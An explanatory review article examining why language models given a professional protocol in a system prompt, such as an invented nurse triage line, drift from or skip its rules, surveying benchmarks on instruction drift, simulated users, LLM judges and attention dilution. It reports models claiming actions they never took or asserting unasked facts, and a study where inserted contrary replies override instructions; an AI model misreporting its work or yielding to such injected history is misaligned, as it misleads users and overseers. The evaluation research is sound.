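# Why language models told to follow a professional protocol often do not

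## Protocol instructions and what counts as following them

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a sequence. Clinics, law firms and companies now use these models for work that has a set procedure, such as answering a nurse's telephone line, interviewing a new client or handling complaints at a bank. A profession's set procedure is called a *protocol*. It covers the steps, their order, the conditions that change them, what the professional must not do and what the professional must ask. People usually give a model a protocol by writing it in plain language in the *system prompt*, a text placed before the conversation that sets the model's role and rules.

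The name suggests a setting or a small program. A system prompt is neither, and much of the trouble with protocols starts there.

### How the system prompt reaches the model

A developer's software stores a conversation as a list of messages, each labeled system, user or assistant. A formatting script called the chat template turns that list into one long sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), with special marker tokens where the speaker changes. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for developers who work with open models, describes the chat as "still just a sequence of tokens". After every reply, the software adds the new messages to the end, and the model works from the whole sequence again. By the twentieth message, the system prompt is still at the start, unchanged, but a lot of other text follows it.

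Nothing in the model's design separates the clinic's rules, which come first, from the caller's small talk. Attention, the operation that weighs earlier tokens when the model computes the next one, applies to both. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (Shbita, Hind and colleagues at IBM, 2026) describes this as the lack of any built-in distinction between instructions to execute and data to read.

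An ordinary booking program that requires a date of birth will not continue until someone fills in the field. In a system prompt, the same requirement is another sentence in the text the model uses to predict its reply. It makes the model more likely to ask for the date of birth, but no second component checks whether it did. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test of customer-service models, includes both rules enforced by software and rules that are only written down. Its database rejects a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile. The airline's baggage allowance appears only in the policy text, so the model itself has to work out how many bags the customer must pay for.

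A system prompt gets its force from training. Developers first train a "base" model on a broad range of text, and this model will continue any document. *Post-training* then teaches it to follow instructions and behave as an assistant, mostly with examples in the form of conversations. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on an open model of the same name, describes a post-training process whose five stages all use a single conversation format, with special tokens marking system, developer, user and assistant messages. The model learns what these markers mean only from such examples. Hugging Face describes two chat models that were trained from the same base model but use different markers, and either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. If the marker that opens the assistant's turn is missing, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

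The large developers publish descriptions of the behavior they train their models toward. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks OpenAI's own messages above those of the business that builds an application, and the business's above the user's. (OpenAI calls the business's text a "developer message"; it is also commonly called a system prompt.) OpenAI updated the document again in August 2026 (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). The company also trains models directly to rank instructions by source (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, *IH-Challenge*, 2026). Anthropic wants its model Claude to treat a business's instructions roughly as an employee treats those of a fairly trusted employer (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, *Claude's Constitution*, 2026).

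Both companies concede that their models do not always behave as the documents describe. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that training can lag behind the document and cannot cover every situation that arises in real use. A model can also produce the right output in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. A single clinic's in-house protocol is probably such a situation. A ranking of sources also helps only when the sources conflict. A caller who describes a sore knee has not contradicted the clinic, so the model can follow the ranking and still skip a step.

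### A triage line, and the kinds of rule in its protocol

Suppose a clinic runs a telephone triage line, on which nurses decide what care callers need and how urgently. It puts a model on the line with this (invented) system prompt:

> You are the nurse on a telephone triage line. Advise only on where the patient should get care and how soon.
>
> 1. Ask the patient's age.
> 2. Ask about danger signs (chest pain, trouble breathing, heavy bleeding, confusion) before giving any advice.
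> 3. If the caller reports chest pain, send the patient to emergency care.
> 4. Never name a dose of any medicine.
> 5. Before the call ends, summarize what you heard and what you advised, and ask the caller to confirm it.

The short prompt contains several kinds of rule, and models break them in different ways. The restriction to where and how soon is a *standing limit*, which applies to every reply. Rule 4 is a *prohibition* on one particular act. It may be irrelevant for most of a call and then matter a great deal when a parent asks how much paracetamol to give.

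Rule 1 is a *duty to ask*. The advice can read well even when the model breaks this rule, so a reviewer has to notice that a question is missing. Rule 2 is both a duty to ask and an *ordered step*, so asking the right question in the wrong place counts as a breach. Rule 5 also has a fixed place, at the end. Rule 3 is a *condition* that applies to a minority of calls, which the model must recognize from the caller's own words, such as "it's like someone sitting on me".

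Some rules also depend on others. Rule 3 applies only when a caller reports chest pain, and some callers will report it only if the model follows rule 2 and asks about danger signs. A model that never asks could miss a heart attack without breaking rule 3 as written.

### Outcome and process

A caller says that she tripped and twisted her ankle. Without asking her age or checking for danger signs, the model suggests a walk-in clinic in the morning. A doctor who reads the transcript agrees with the suggestion. The call has *outcome compliance* because the end result is the one the task called for. It lacks *process compliance*, which requires the model to take the necessary steps in the necessary order.

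Skipping the question about danger signs matters even though this caller got good advice. Another caller could open with the same sentence after falling because of a sudden pain in his chest, and the same reply would send him to the walk-in clinic in the morning. The question is meant to identify callers like him. A model scored only on where callers end up would get full marks despite skipping it, until such a caller rang.

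Yao and colleagues point out that their scoring can accept a product return even when the model broke the policy by processing it without the customer's explicit confirmation. In *CXBENCH*, a test built on regulated services, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call a run with the right outcome and a broken process a *false-pass*. What a model says is also part of the process. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) score what a model did separately from what it told the customer about the rules, and also check whether it claimed actions that it never took. A triage model that skips the danger signs and then tells the caller "you have no danger signs" has both missed a required step and made a claim it has no basis for.

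The reverse failure exists too. A model can ask every question in order, hear that the patient is confused, and recommend a nap.

Process compliance is hard to score because protocols written for people leave things to common sense. If a caller's first words are "crushing chest pain", a nurse would send the patient to emergency care without hesitation. It is unclear from the text above whether a model must still ask the patient's age first, so whoever builds the test has to decide, and two reasonable test builders could score the same call differently.

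### Why whole protocols fail more often than single rules

Take a protocol of ten steps and a model that completes each of them 95% of the time. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance that a call contains all ten is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

The model follows 95% of the rules but completes all ten steps properly in only 60% of the calls. Both figures describe the same behavior, so it matters which one a study reports. To complete all ten steps in 95% of calls, the model would need to follow each one about 99.5% of the time.

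Assuming that failures are independent is a simplification. The share of complete calls could be as high as 95%, if all the failures fell in the same calls, or as low as 50%, if no two failures shared a call. Real protocols lie between these extremes, and their steps tend to be related, as rules 2 and 3 are.

The same arithmetic applies to repetition. Software usually picks each token partly at random, in line with the probabilities that the model assigns, so the same caller with the same complaint can get a different conversation each time. Yao and colleagues proposed a measure for this, *pass^k*: the chance that all *k* independent trials of a task succeed, averaged across tasks. A model that succeeds in 80% of trials on a task has a pass^4 of

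$$0.8^4 \approx 0.41.$$

An older measure with a similar name, pass@k, gives the chance that *at least one* of *k* trials succeeds. For the same model and *k* = 4, it is 99.8%. This measure suits programming, where a developer can run four attempts through a test suite and keep one that works, but a caller with chest pain gets only one attempt.

The averaging across tasks matters. A model that scores 80% on every task has a pass^4 of 41%, while one that always succeeds on half the tasks and manages 60% on the rest has the same 80% average and a pass^4 of about 56%. Researchers estimate the figure for a task by running it *n* times, counting the *c* successes, and computing

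$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

which is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes. With six successes in eight runs, 15 of the 70 possible groups of four qualify, or 21%.

### Telling failures apart

Two models can have the same score on the triage protocol and need quite different repairs. Three distinctions help to separate the cases.

A model can break a protocol from the start or only later in the conversation. One model gives advice in its first reply without asking about danger signs. Another asks everything it should, keeps to its role for fifteen turns, and then names a dose. Only the second may be a case of *instruction drift*, a fall in how well a model follows an unchanged instruction as the conversation lengthens. But if nobody asked about a dose until the sixteenth turn, the model might have named one just as readily at the second. To show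 drift, a test has to make the same request early and late in the conversation.

The clinic wrote down its ban on doses, but not that a fever in a newborn needs urgent attention, because any triage nurse knows that. Many tests tell a model to act as a nurse or a therapist and then score it against professional standards that appear nowhere in the prompt. A model that breaks a written rule has failed to follow an instruction, but to follow an unwritten rule, it has to recall the rule and recognize that it applies. When a model breaks an unwritten rule, the easiest fix may be to add the rule to the prompt.

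A model may break a protocol because it doesn't know a rule or because it doesn't apply a rule it knows. When asked directly, a model may well say that chest tightness with breathlessness calls for emergency care. But the same model may recommend an antacid to a patient who calls about heartburn and mentions a tight chest in passing. The *knowing-applying gap* is the difference between how often a model can state or recognize a rule and how often it acts on it. OpenAI's Model Spec includes something similar under "execution errors", where an assistant understands the task but still gets it wrong, for example by giving the wrong medication dosage. Measuring the gap requires testing the same material in both a quiz and a conversation. The quiz is easier in one important respect, because the model can tell from the question which rule is being tested.

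### Simulated users and LLM judges

Hundreds of test calls with real patients would be slow, costly and in some cases dangerous. Most researchers therefore have a second language model play the patient, client or customer. This *simulated user* talks to the model under test, following private instructions that describe, for example, who the person is, what they want and what they know.

Simulated users' most troublesome habit for testing protocols is giving information too early. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) checked simulated customers against their own instructions, which told them to wait until the service agent asked for a piece of information. Volunteering it early was the most common breach. One customer opened by giving a name and telephone number before the agent had asked for either. If a simulated caller to the triage line begins "I'm 54, no chest pain, breathing fine",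 the test can't show whether the model would have asked about those things, and the outcome score hardly changes. Simulated users also make things up. One said it was turning off its phone's airplane mode but never did.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people take the simulator's place in τ-bench. Compared with these people, the simulated customers were too cooperative and too alike, seldom pushed back when the agent made a mistake, and rated the service too highly. Simulated customers like these barely test whether an agent will keep to a prohibition when a parent insists.

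*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that subtracting a fixed amount would correct for all this. Compared with tests on real participants in four countries, tests with simulated users overstated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. The simulated users were also poorer stand-ins for some groups of speakers than for others.

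A short program can search a transcript for a number followed by "milligrams", but it cannot easily check whether a closing summary is faithful to what the caller said. For questions of meaning, researchers often use an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores another model's replies against written criteria.

*BabelJudge* (2026) lists biases that earlier studies had documented in such judges: a preference for whichever answer comes first, for longer answers, and for answers from the judge's own family of models. The preference for length is the obvious worry with protocols, since a judge could give a long, warm summary credit for a confirmation that the caller never gave. The size of this bias depends on the judge, so a team has to test the one it uses. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that some model families favored longer answers while Claude leaned toward shorter ones, and *Reliability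 without Validity* (2026) measured almost no length bias in its own setting.

Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites evidence that larger and more accurate models make highly correlated errors, even when they come from different companies, so several judges can agree on a wrong verdict. When following a rule leaves a record in a log, an automated check of the log is a useful addition to the judge's verdict. Jain and Sandhu compared their judge's verdicts with a record of what the simulated customers had done, and found conversations in which the judge had passed every criterion even though the customer had skipped a required action. A log won't show that a question about chest pain was never asked, so someone who knows triage has to read the calls to catch the omission.

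## How rule-following changes as a conversation lengthens

Researchers measure instruction drift by giving a model a rule, continuing the conversation, and checking later replies against the rule. The first tests of this kind were short. *SysBench* (2024) placed its rules in the system prompt and contained 500 conversations averaging five turns each. Multi-IF (He, Jin and colleagues, 2024) had three turns and added a rule at the second and the third. All 14 models in that test did worse with every turn. The score of OpenAI's o1-preview fell from 0.877 to 0.707, according to *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026). Li and colleagues (2024) observed significant drift within eight rounds of conversation, according to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026).

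Multi-IF's result has two possible causes. By the last turn the conversation was longer, but the model also had more rules to follow.

### Fifty turns under the same rules

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) extended the conversation to 50 turns. They drew 1,446 rules from logs of real chats, such as "Don't use any pronouns" and "Write 2 paragraphs". They had a language model invent a day's activities for each of 200 fictional people and write the questions each person might ask an assistant during the day. Eleven models answered the same questions under different rules.

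The seven settings differ in how the rules are introduced. One setting gives a single rule at the start, and another gives three. In two settings, the user replaces the rule every five or every ten turns. In two more, the user adds a rule at those same intervals until there are three. The last setting uses an irregular mixture of additions and replacements. Each setting has 200 conversations, for a total of 1,400. A reply succeeds only if it satisfies every rule in force at that turn. The table shows how many percentage points the share of successful replies fell between the first turn and the fiftieth.

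| How the rules arrive | Rules in force at turns 1 and 50 | Average fall, 11 models | Fall for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at the start | 1 and 1 | 26 | 10.5 |
| Three at the start | 3 and 3 | 38 | 24 |
| One, replaced every ten turns | 1 and 1 | 23 | 11.5 |
| One, with another every ten turns up to three | 1 and 3 | 65 | 40 |
| Mixture | varies | 27 | 9 |

Canaverde and colleagues write these falls with a percent sign, which could be read as a relative loss. The numbers themselves settle the matter. With 200 conversations in a setting, one conversation is worth half a point, and nearly every model's figure is a multiple of a half. Relative losses would not come out so evenly. The distinction matters because a model that goes from 60% to 34% has lost 26 points but 43% of its successes. (For added rules, the paper's text gives an average fall of 63 points. The 65 in the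 table is for the ten-turn version alone.)

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was the best model overall and held up fairly well with a single rule. With three rules, given together or one at a time, fewer than 60% of its replies at turn 50 satisfied all of them. The smallest of the three Google Gemma 3 models tested, with 4 billion parameters, lost 93.5 percentage points when rules accumulated, so at most 6.5% of its final replies can have succeeded.

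The fall of 65 points overstates the effect of length, since it compares replies under one rule with replies under three. The setting with three rules from the start is a fairer comparison, but even there some of the extra loss arises because a reply must follow all three rules to succeed. Suppose a model follows each rule 90% of the time at first and 70% at the end, and that its failures are independent. Its success rate with one rule falls by 20 points. With three rules it falls from 73% to 34%, almost twice as much, although compliance with each rule falls by the same amount in both cases.

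Adding rules one at a time seems to make models follow them less well. Once the third rule had arrived, at turn 11 or turn 21, models did worse than when they received all three at the start, even though the number of rules and the length of the conversation were the same. A protocol in a system prompt is more like receiving all the rules at the start, at least until a caller starts asking the model to answer in particular ways.

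Whenever the user replaced the old rule with a new one, average performance returned to about its first-turn level, even at turn 41. But it then fell quickly, and by turn 50, the tenth turn under the new rule, it was 23 points below its level at turn 41. That is nearly as large a fall as occurred over the whole conversation under a rule given at the start. The time since the user stated a rule therefore can't fully explain the decline, because performance fell less over the same number of turns early in the conversation than late.

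Part of the fall for a single rule may have occurred because the software dropped the rule from the model's input. The user had stated the rule only in the first message, and when a conversation grew longer than a model could take in at once, the software kept only the more recent part. Conversations with GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, averaged 95,000 tokens in this setting, with wide variation, and some models did reach their input limit. This can't explain the average fall of 27 points in the mixed setting, where the user had stated every active rule within the previous 15 turns.

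Errors by the judge are a smaller concern. In a check on answers written to follow or break a rule, it wrongly rejected 11.5% of those that followed the rule and wrongly accepted fewer than 1% of those that broke it. The wrong rejections lower all the scores, especially with three rules. They probably don't cause the decline, because the judge had no information about the conversation's length when it scored each reply.

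SEQUOR's rules govern style, language, format and length, and they apply to every reply, like the standing limits in the triage example. None requires the model to question a caller before giving advice, or to recognize a condition that arises once in thirty calls. The rules also come from the user, whose questions follow a fixed script, so the user never objects to a reply. Ten of the eleven models have open weights, which anyone can download, and most date from 2025.

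### Voice agents partway through a procedure

A model following a procedure can lose track of which step it is on. *IHBench* (Salimi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests this with models that take in speech directly. Each conversation follows an ordered workflow from one of ten fields, including healthcare, telecoms and financial services. In a typical workflow, the agent confirms the customer's identity, checks the account, processes the request and confirms the changes. At chosen points the customer interrupts mid-sentence, and the model has to handle the interruption and resume from the right step.

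In one conversation, a customer interrupts to correct an email address that the agent is reading back. The agent is supposed to send a summary after reading back the address, so a good reply accepts the correction and sends the summary. The customer would probably also be happy with a bad reply that accepts the correction and promises to use it but leaves out the summary.

Salimi and colleagues tested 27 configurations on 428 interruptions, counting the same model with and without reasoning as two configurations. A judge compared each reply with GPT-4o Audio's reply at the same point and picked the one that better advanced the procedure. For each of the other 26 configurations, the team fitted a curve relating its chance of winning to the depth of the conversation. In 24 of them, the chance fell as the conversation went on. The exceptions were GPT Realtime 1.5 and GPT Realtime 2, both later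 versions of a model whose chance of winning did fall.

The average slope was −0.030 per turn. It is measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so it doesn't mean a loss of three percentage points per turn. For a model that starts by winning 80% of its comparisons, the effect of 20 more turns is

$$\ln\frac{0.80}{0.20} - 20 \times 0.030 = 1.386 - 0.600 = 0.786,$$

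$$\frac{e^{0.786}}{1+e^{0.786}} \approx 0.69.$$

The win rate falls from 80% to about 69%. It would fall to 58% at the average slope of the open-weight configurations (−0.053) and to 74% at that of the closed ones (−0.016). The 80% starting point is only illustrative, and the best configuration in the study won 73% of its comparisons overall.

A win rate shows how a model did relative to GPT-4o Audio at the same depth in the conversation. The true decline is steeper than these slopes suggest if GPT-4o Audio also got worse as conversations went on, and gentler if it got better. If it got worse, the two flat models may have been declining too. Salimi and colleagues read the slopes as evidence that the task becomes harder with depth, which is plausible, but a comparison with another model can't establish it.

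A customer who interrupts at the twelfth turn is also usually further through the procedure than one who interrupts at the second, and the later steps may be harder in themselves. A test can avoid this problem by controlling the difficulty of each turn. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this in a 100-turn task, and compares models that see the full history with models that instead receive a verified record of the current state. However, it tests reasoning, not obedience to a protocol.

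Some failures in IHBench have little to do with conversation length. When the customer just says "mm-hm", the agent should continue its sentence from where it stopped. The GPT models did this correctly between 7% and 31% of the time, and Google's Gemini 2.5 models between 62% and 68%. The newer Gemini 3 models did so only 13% to 32% of the time, so a later release may not follow a particular rule any better.

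### More turns or more rules

*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) varied the length of the conversation and the number of rules separately. It covers 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which are recent but not the leading models of December 2026. Each conversation has four to ten user turns, which introduce one to three rules about format, and a program checks whether the final reply satisfies them all.

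The models passed 33.4% of the tasks on average with one rule, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three, so each extra rule multiplied the pass rate by about 0.6. The pass rate was low even with one rule because rules such as placing a keyword at an exact position are hard to follow exactly. If the failures had been independent, the pass rate would have fallen to 11% with two rules and under 4% with three, so the failures must have tended to occur in the same replies. The share of individual rules that the models satisfied hardly changed as rules accumulated, and the pass rate fell because a longer list gave them more chances to miss one.

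Conversation length had no detectable effect on how often models followed rules. They followed rules as often in ten-turn conversations as in four-turn ones, and they followed a rule given in the opening message as often as one given in the final request.

Xu and colleagues ran a second set of tasks closer to professional work, with rules such as keeping to a persona or staying within a certain scope. The models satisfied 90.6% of the individual requirements, but the share of tasks they passed fell from 75.7% with one to three requirements to 28.3% with 15 to 20. The analysis of conversation length covers only the format rules, so it does not show whether models keep to a persona equally well over ten turns.

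Even without a conversation, a model can fail to follow its rules simply because there are too many. Kutomanov measured this by having models replace words in a meaningless text. Each rule tells the model to replace one word with another, so all the rules are equally hard and a program can check every replacement. He defines a model's *instruction capacity* as the number of rules it can follow at a chosen level of accuracy. For GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, the capacity at 95% accuracy was 37 or 38 rules. It dropped to 18 or 19 when the words to be replaced were packed as densely as possible into the text.

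That 95% applies to single replacements. If failures were independent, a text that used each of 37 rules once would be entirely correct only about 15% of the time. Word replacement is also a narrow task, so the capacity measured here is not the number of clinical rules that will fit in a prompt. The experiment is useful because it isolates the number of rules from everything else that makes a real protocol hard to follow.

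Other single-prompt studies also find that compliance falls as rules are added, but the point where it starts to fall depends on the task and the measure. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found a distinct drop for nearly all its models once a prompt contained more than 15 rules. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested prompts with 10 to 160 rules. Kutomanov reports that by 80 rules, almost every reply from each of its five models broke at least one rule, regardless of the list's format or position in the prompt.

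Compliance depends on where rules appear in a conversation as well as how many there are. In MMMT-IF, a 2024 test that Kutomanov also reviews, users asked questions about images for up to 20 turns and scattered up to six rules among their questions. The share of rules that the models followed fell from 0.81 to 0.64. When the researchers repeated all the rules at the end of the input, compliance rose by 22 points on average. The number of rules had not changed, so the models must have had trouble with rules scattered through the conversation.

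ComplexIF, by contrast, found no effect of length. Its conversations may be too short to show one, as Xu and colleagues suggest when they point to SEQUOR. But scores on SEQUOR's replaced rules fell 23 points within ten turns, so length is at best a partial explanation. The studies also differ in who wrote the earlier replies. In SEQUOR, each model continues from its own replies, including any that broke the rule. In ComplexIF, the model under test writes only the last reply, and GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 writes the earlier ones. A model that continues from a more careful model's replies may look steadier than it would after ten turns of its own. Neither study tested this directly, and they also used different models and rules.

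Someone testing a triage line can use a prepared transcript with a good nurse's replies to check whether the model can take over a call at the fifteenth turn. Seeing how the model conducts the call up to that point requires letting it handle the call from the beginning.

### Tests in which length did little harm

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, dispute the idea that models keep getting worse as a conversation continues. They compared three models (two versions of Llama 3.1, and Qwen2 7B) with GPT-4.1 as a reference. At each turn they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

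$$D_t = \sum_y q_t(y)\,\ln\frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}.$$

Here *q* is the probability the tested model gives each possible next token *y*, and *p* is the probability GPT-4.1 gives it. *D* is zero when the two models' predictions are identical, and it should rise from turn to turn if drift accumulates.

In two experiments, the models' divergence moved up and down around a fairly steady level instead of growing as the conversation lengthened. That level differed between models. In one experiment, the models had to rewrite a passage as three formal bullet points for eight turns while the user pressed for a more conversational tone and a personal anecdote. In the other, they played the customers in τ-bench.

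Dongre and colleagues go further and propose that something pulls a model back whenever it strays. Their evidence is a line fitted to the change in divergence from one turn to the next,

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b\,D_t,$$

where a negative *b* means that high values tend to be followed by falls. For the two Llama models in the rewriting task, *b* was −1.05 and −1.43. But a series of unrelated readings scattered around a fixed average would give a *b* of about −1 as well, since an unusually high reading is normally followed by a more ordinary one. The fit supports the claim that divergence stayed level over eight turns. It gives little reason to believe in a restoring force.

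A model can also keep breaking a rule after its divergence levels off. In the paper's example, the smaller Llama model kept to a 130-word limit in its first reply, then wrote replies of 170 and 160 words. Similarly, a triage model that settles into skipping the closing summary has stopped drifting but still isn't following the clinic's protocol.

In *Is Length Really A Liability?*, Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026) asked three small models 999 factual yes-or-no questions, either immediately or as the last turn of a conversation of 6, 11, 16 or 21 turns. The earlier turns were procedural chatter, talk about related subjects, vague talk about things that don't exist, or the same vague talk with hints toward the wrong answer. The models could also answer "I don't know".

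Accuracy mostly held steady or improved as conversations lengthened. Phi-4-mini became more accurate under all four kinds of talk, even the misleading one. The clear exception was Qwen2.5-7B. As the misleading conversation grew, it became less accurate but more confident, answering "I don't know" less often. Twenty turns of chatter did not have this effect. The test measured factual accuracy, which a model can maintain while failing to ask about chest pain. Still, the effect of length depended on the model and on what the turns contained, which is a good reason to distrust any single rate of decline "per turn".

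The contrary evidence closest to the clinic's situation comes from Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*. They gave seven models, most of them current in spring 2026, a single lasting rule and then steered the conversation through related requests that did not repeat it. On average, 90.9% of replies at turn 3 both answered the request and kept the rule, compared with 90.0% at turn 12. Most of the failures came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 62.4% overall even though it had the best score on ComplexIF's format rules. A good result on one test of rule-following therefore appears to be a poor guide to results on another. The paper's breakdown by type of rule conflicts with its overall scores (GPT-5.4-mini has 98.4% overall, but its five category scores average 89%), so the finer comparisons are less trustworthy than the finding that the average stayed nearly flat.

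Zhu and Yuan also tested the six other models over 50 turns, with rules about numbers, format and logic. Compliance was 94.4% at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50. Each figure is based on 72 replies, so the difference between turn 12 and turn 50 is three replies. This drop is much smaller than the average loss of 26 points in SEQUOR, and newer models may account for some of the gap. The sample is too small to rule out a modest decline.

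After each failure in the main test, the researchers asked the model, in a copy of the conversation, to state the rule. It could do so in 70 of 79 cases, and in all seven of the failures at turn 50. In five of those seven, the model broke a rule about numbers by miscounting something in its own reply, a mistake it could as easily have made at the start.

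## Why the conversation comes to outweigh the instruction

Zhu and Yuan's test showed that a model can break a rule it can still state. Researchers have proposed three reasons why a rule might lose its effect during a conversation. The growing conversation may draw the model's attention away from the rule, the model may continue the pattern of its earlier replies, or it may take on the wording and wishes of the person it is talking to.

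### A fixed prompt in a growing text

For each new token, attention gives every earlier token a relevance score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights:

$$w_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}},$$

where *z_j* is the score of token *j*. The model mixes information from the earlier tokens in proportion to these weights. They always add up to 1, so a new token can gain weight only if other tokens lose some.

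Take a system prompt of *s* tokens in a conversation with *n* other tokens, and let each prompt token score *a* points higher than each of the others. The prompt's share of the attention is

$$\frac{s\,e^{a}}{s\,e^{a}+n}.$$

With *s* = 500 and *a* = 2, a prompt token gets about 7.4 times the weight of a token outside the prompt, but the prompt's share still falls from 0.79 when *n* is 1,000 to 0.16 when *n* is 20,000. To keep the share at 0.79, the score advantage would have to rise from 2 to about 5.

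This is only an illustration. A real model has many attention heads, each with its own weights, and the tokens of a prompt don't all have the same score. A token can also receive a large share of attention and still have little influence on the reply.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed the attention account of drift in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other for eight rounds, each under a different system prompt. One copy might have to reply in French while the other had to respond with lots of joy. To test the French speaker at a given round, the researchers replaced its partner's message with a fixed question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and a program estimated how likely the answer was to be in French. This kept the questions comparable between early and late rounds. Across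 200 conversations, the model gradually stopped following its prompt as each conversation went on. GPT-3.5 Turbo did better, but its score still fell by 10%. Both models date from 2023.

Li and colleagues then tracked attention in LLaMA2-7B, a smaller model from the same family. In the attention head that they plot, the system prompt's share of attention stayed almost flat while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. The formula doesn't predict this pattern. If only the number of tokens mattered, the model's own words would dilute the prompt as much as its partner's words. The researchers suggest that a model's own text stays close to the prompt in its internal representation, while the partner's text brings in something new. They prove a version of this for a much simplified model. They also say that their measurements show "merely the co-occurrence" of drift and falling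 attention.

Their proposed correction, *split-softmax*, gives the prompt more attention while the model is running, without retraining. If the prompt's share of attention is π, the method changes it to π^*k*, with *k* between 0 and 1, and scales the other weights down so the total stays 1. With *k* = 0.5, a share of 0.16 becomes 0.40, and a share of 0.79 becomes 0.89. In tests on LLaMA2-chat-70B, the model followed its prompts better, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, went down. For the same loss on MMLU, split-softmax did at least as well as repeating the system prompt. However, it did better early in the conversation, and repetition did better later. This fits poorly with the attention account, since split-softmax should help most once the prompt's share has fallen furthest. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which a clinic that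 rents a model over the internet doesn't have.

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) offers better evidence that dilution has an effect. Xiang gave small models two different prompts followed by exactly the same text, and measured how far the models' internal states differed. Any difference had to come from the prompts. In trained models, beyond the first layers, the difference shrank roughly in proportion to *t*^−0.6, where *t* is the number of tokens since the prompt, so it fell to about a quarter when there was ten times as much text.

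Xiang then added a bonus to the prompt tokens' attention scores that grew with the logarithm of the text's length, the correction implied by the formula above. In the last measured layer of Pythia-160m, a very small model, the exponent fell from 0.65 to 0.25, so the trace faded much more slowly. An equally strong bonus on a stretch of text just after the prompt lowered the exponent only to 0.53. Dilution therefore seems to make the trace fade in this model.

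The effect on behavior is less clear. Xiang told a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters to answer only in French, while a user writing in English kept asking for the next chapter of a story. Without a bonus, 78% of the eight-turn conversations stayed in French throughout. With one, 84% to 91% did, a gain of two to four conversations out of 32. A constant bonus worked about as well as one that grew with length, but the growing bonus should have worked better if growing dilution were the main reason for the drift. More attention to the instruction may well help, but that doesn't show that a loss of attention caused the problem. Xiang also found that raw attention weights are misleading, because trained models give a lot of weight to tokens that carry no specific information from the prompt. This weakens the evidence from plots like Li and colleagues'.

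Some results on longer conversations also fit the account poorly. In Canaverde and colleagues' 50-turn test, models followed a rule introduced at turn 41 about as well as one introduced at the start, although 40 turns of other text were competing with it. With a fixed *a*, the formula predicts that the later rule would be much weaker from the start. Recent text may score higher, which could explain this, but then a rule's position matters as well as the length of the conversation. Dongre and colleagues found no steady rise in divergence over eight turns, whereas the formula predicts the steepest loss early on. In the example above, another 1,000 tokens reduce the share from 0.79 to 0.65 at the beginning, but only from 0.156 to 0.150 at 20,000. Dilution does occur, but it is probably only part of the reason models break rules late in a conversation.

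Xiang's work suggests that an instruction can also last through the text it shapes. The models wrote freely, and a simple classifier was applied to a short stretch of their output 512 tokens after the prompt. It could no longer detect the prompt's details or genre, but it identified the prompt's language over 80% of the time, against 50% by chance. The language lasted because text in one language tends to continue in that language.

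### Earlier replies as examples to continue

After post-training, a language model still has much of the base model's tendency to continue a text as it began. Each earlier reply therefore serves as an example for later ones, whether it follows the protocol or breaks it.

*Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) tested how many contrary examples it takes to override an instruction. In one task, the user's first message tells the model to answer every question with "USA". The transcript continues with *N* replies of "EU", which the researchers inserted as if the model had written them. The model then answers a new question freely. The researchers tested twelve values of *N* from 1 to 50, with 35 sets of questions for each.

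Five of the tasks call for the same word or sentence every time. Eight others require a new answer each time, such as translating each question into Russian when the inserted replies are in French, or writing casually when they are formal. The researchers tested 13 models on all of these tasks. For seven of the models, the table shows the share of answers that followed the instruction, averaged over all values of *N*.

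| Model | Fixed answers | Fresh answers | Inserted replies at which compliance on fresh answers fell to half or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 62% | 16 |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 10% | 57% | 43 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 32% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 19% | 2 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 4% | 1 |
| Average of all 13 | 27% | 43% | 12 |

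Every model became much less likely to follow the instruction in at least some tasks as *N* grew. The averages depend on which values of *N* the researchers chose, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating how often a model would fail in use. At least for fixed answers, compliance had no significant correlation with scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, or on IFBench, a test of instruction-following.

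Compliance fell too quickly as *N* rose for dilution in a longer transcript to explain it. After three inserted replies, only six of the 13 models still followed fixed-answer instructions more than half the time, though three short questions with short replies add very little text.

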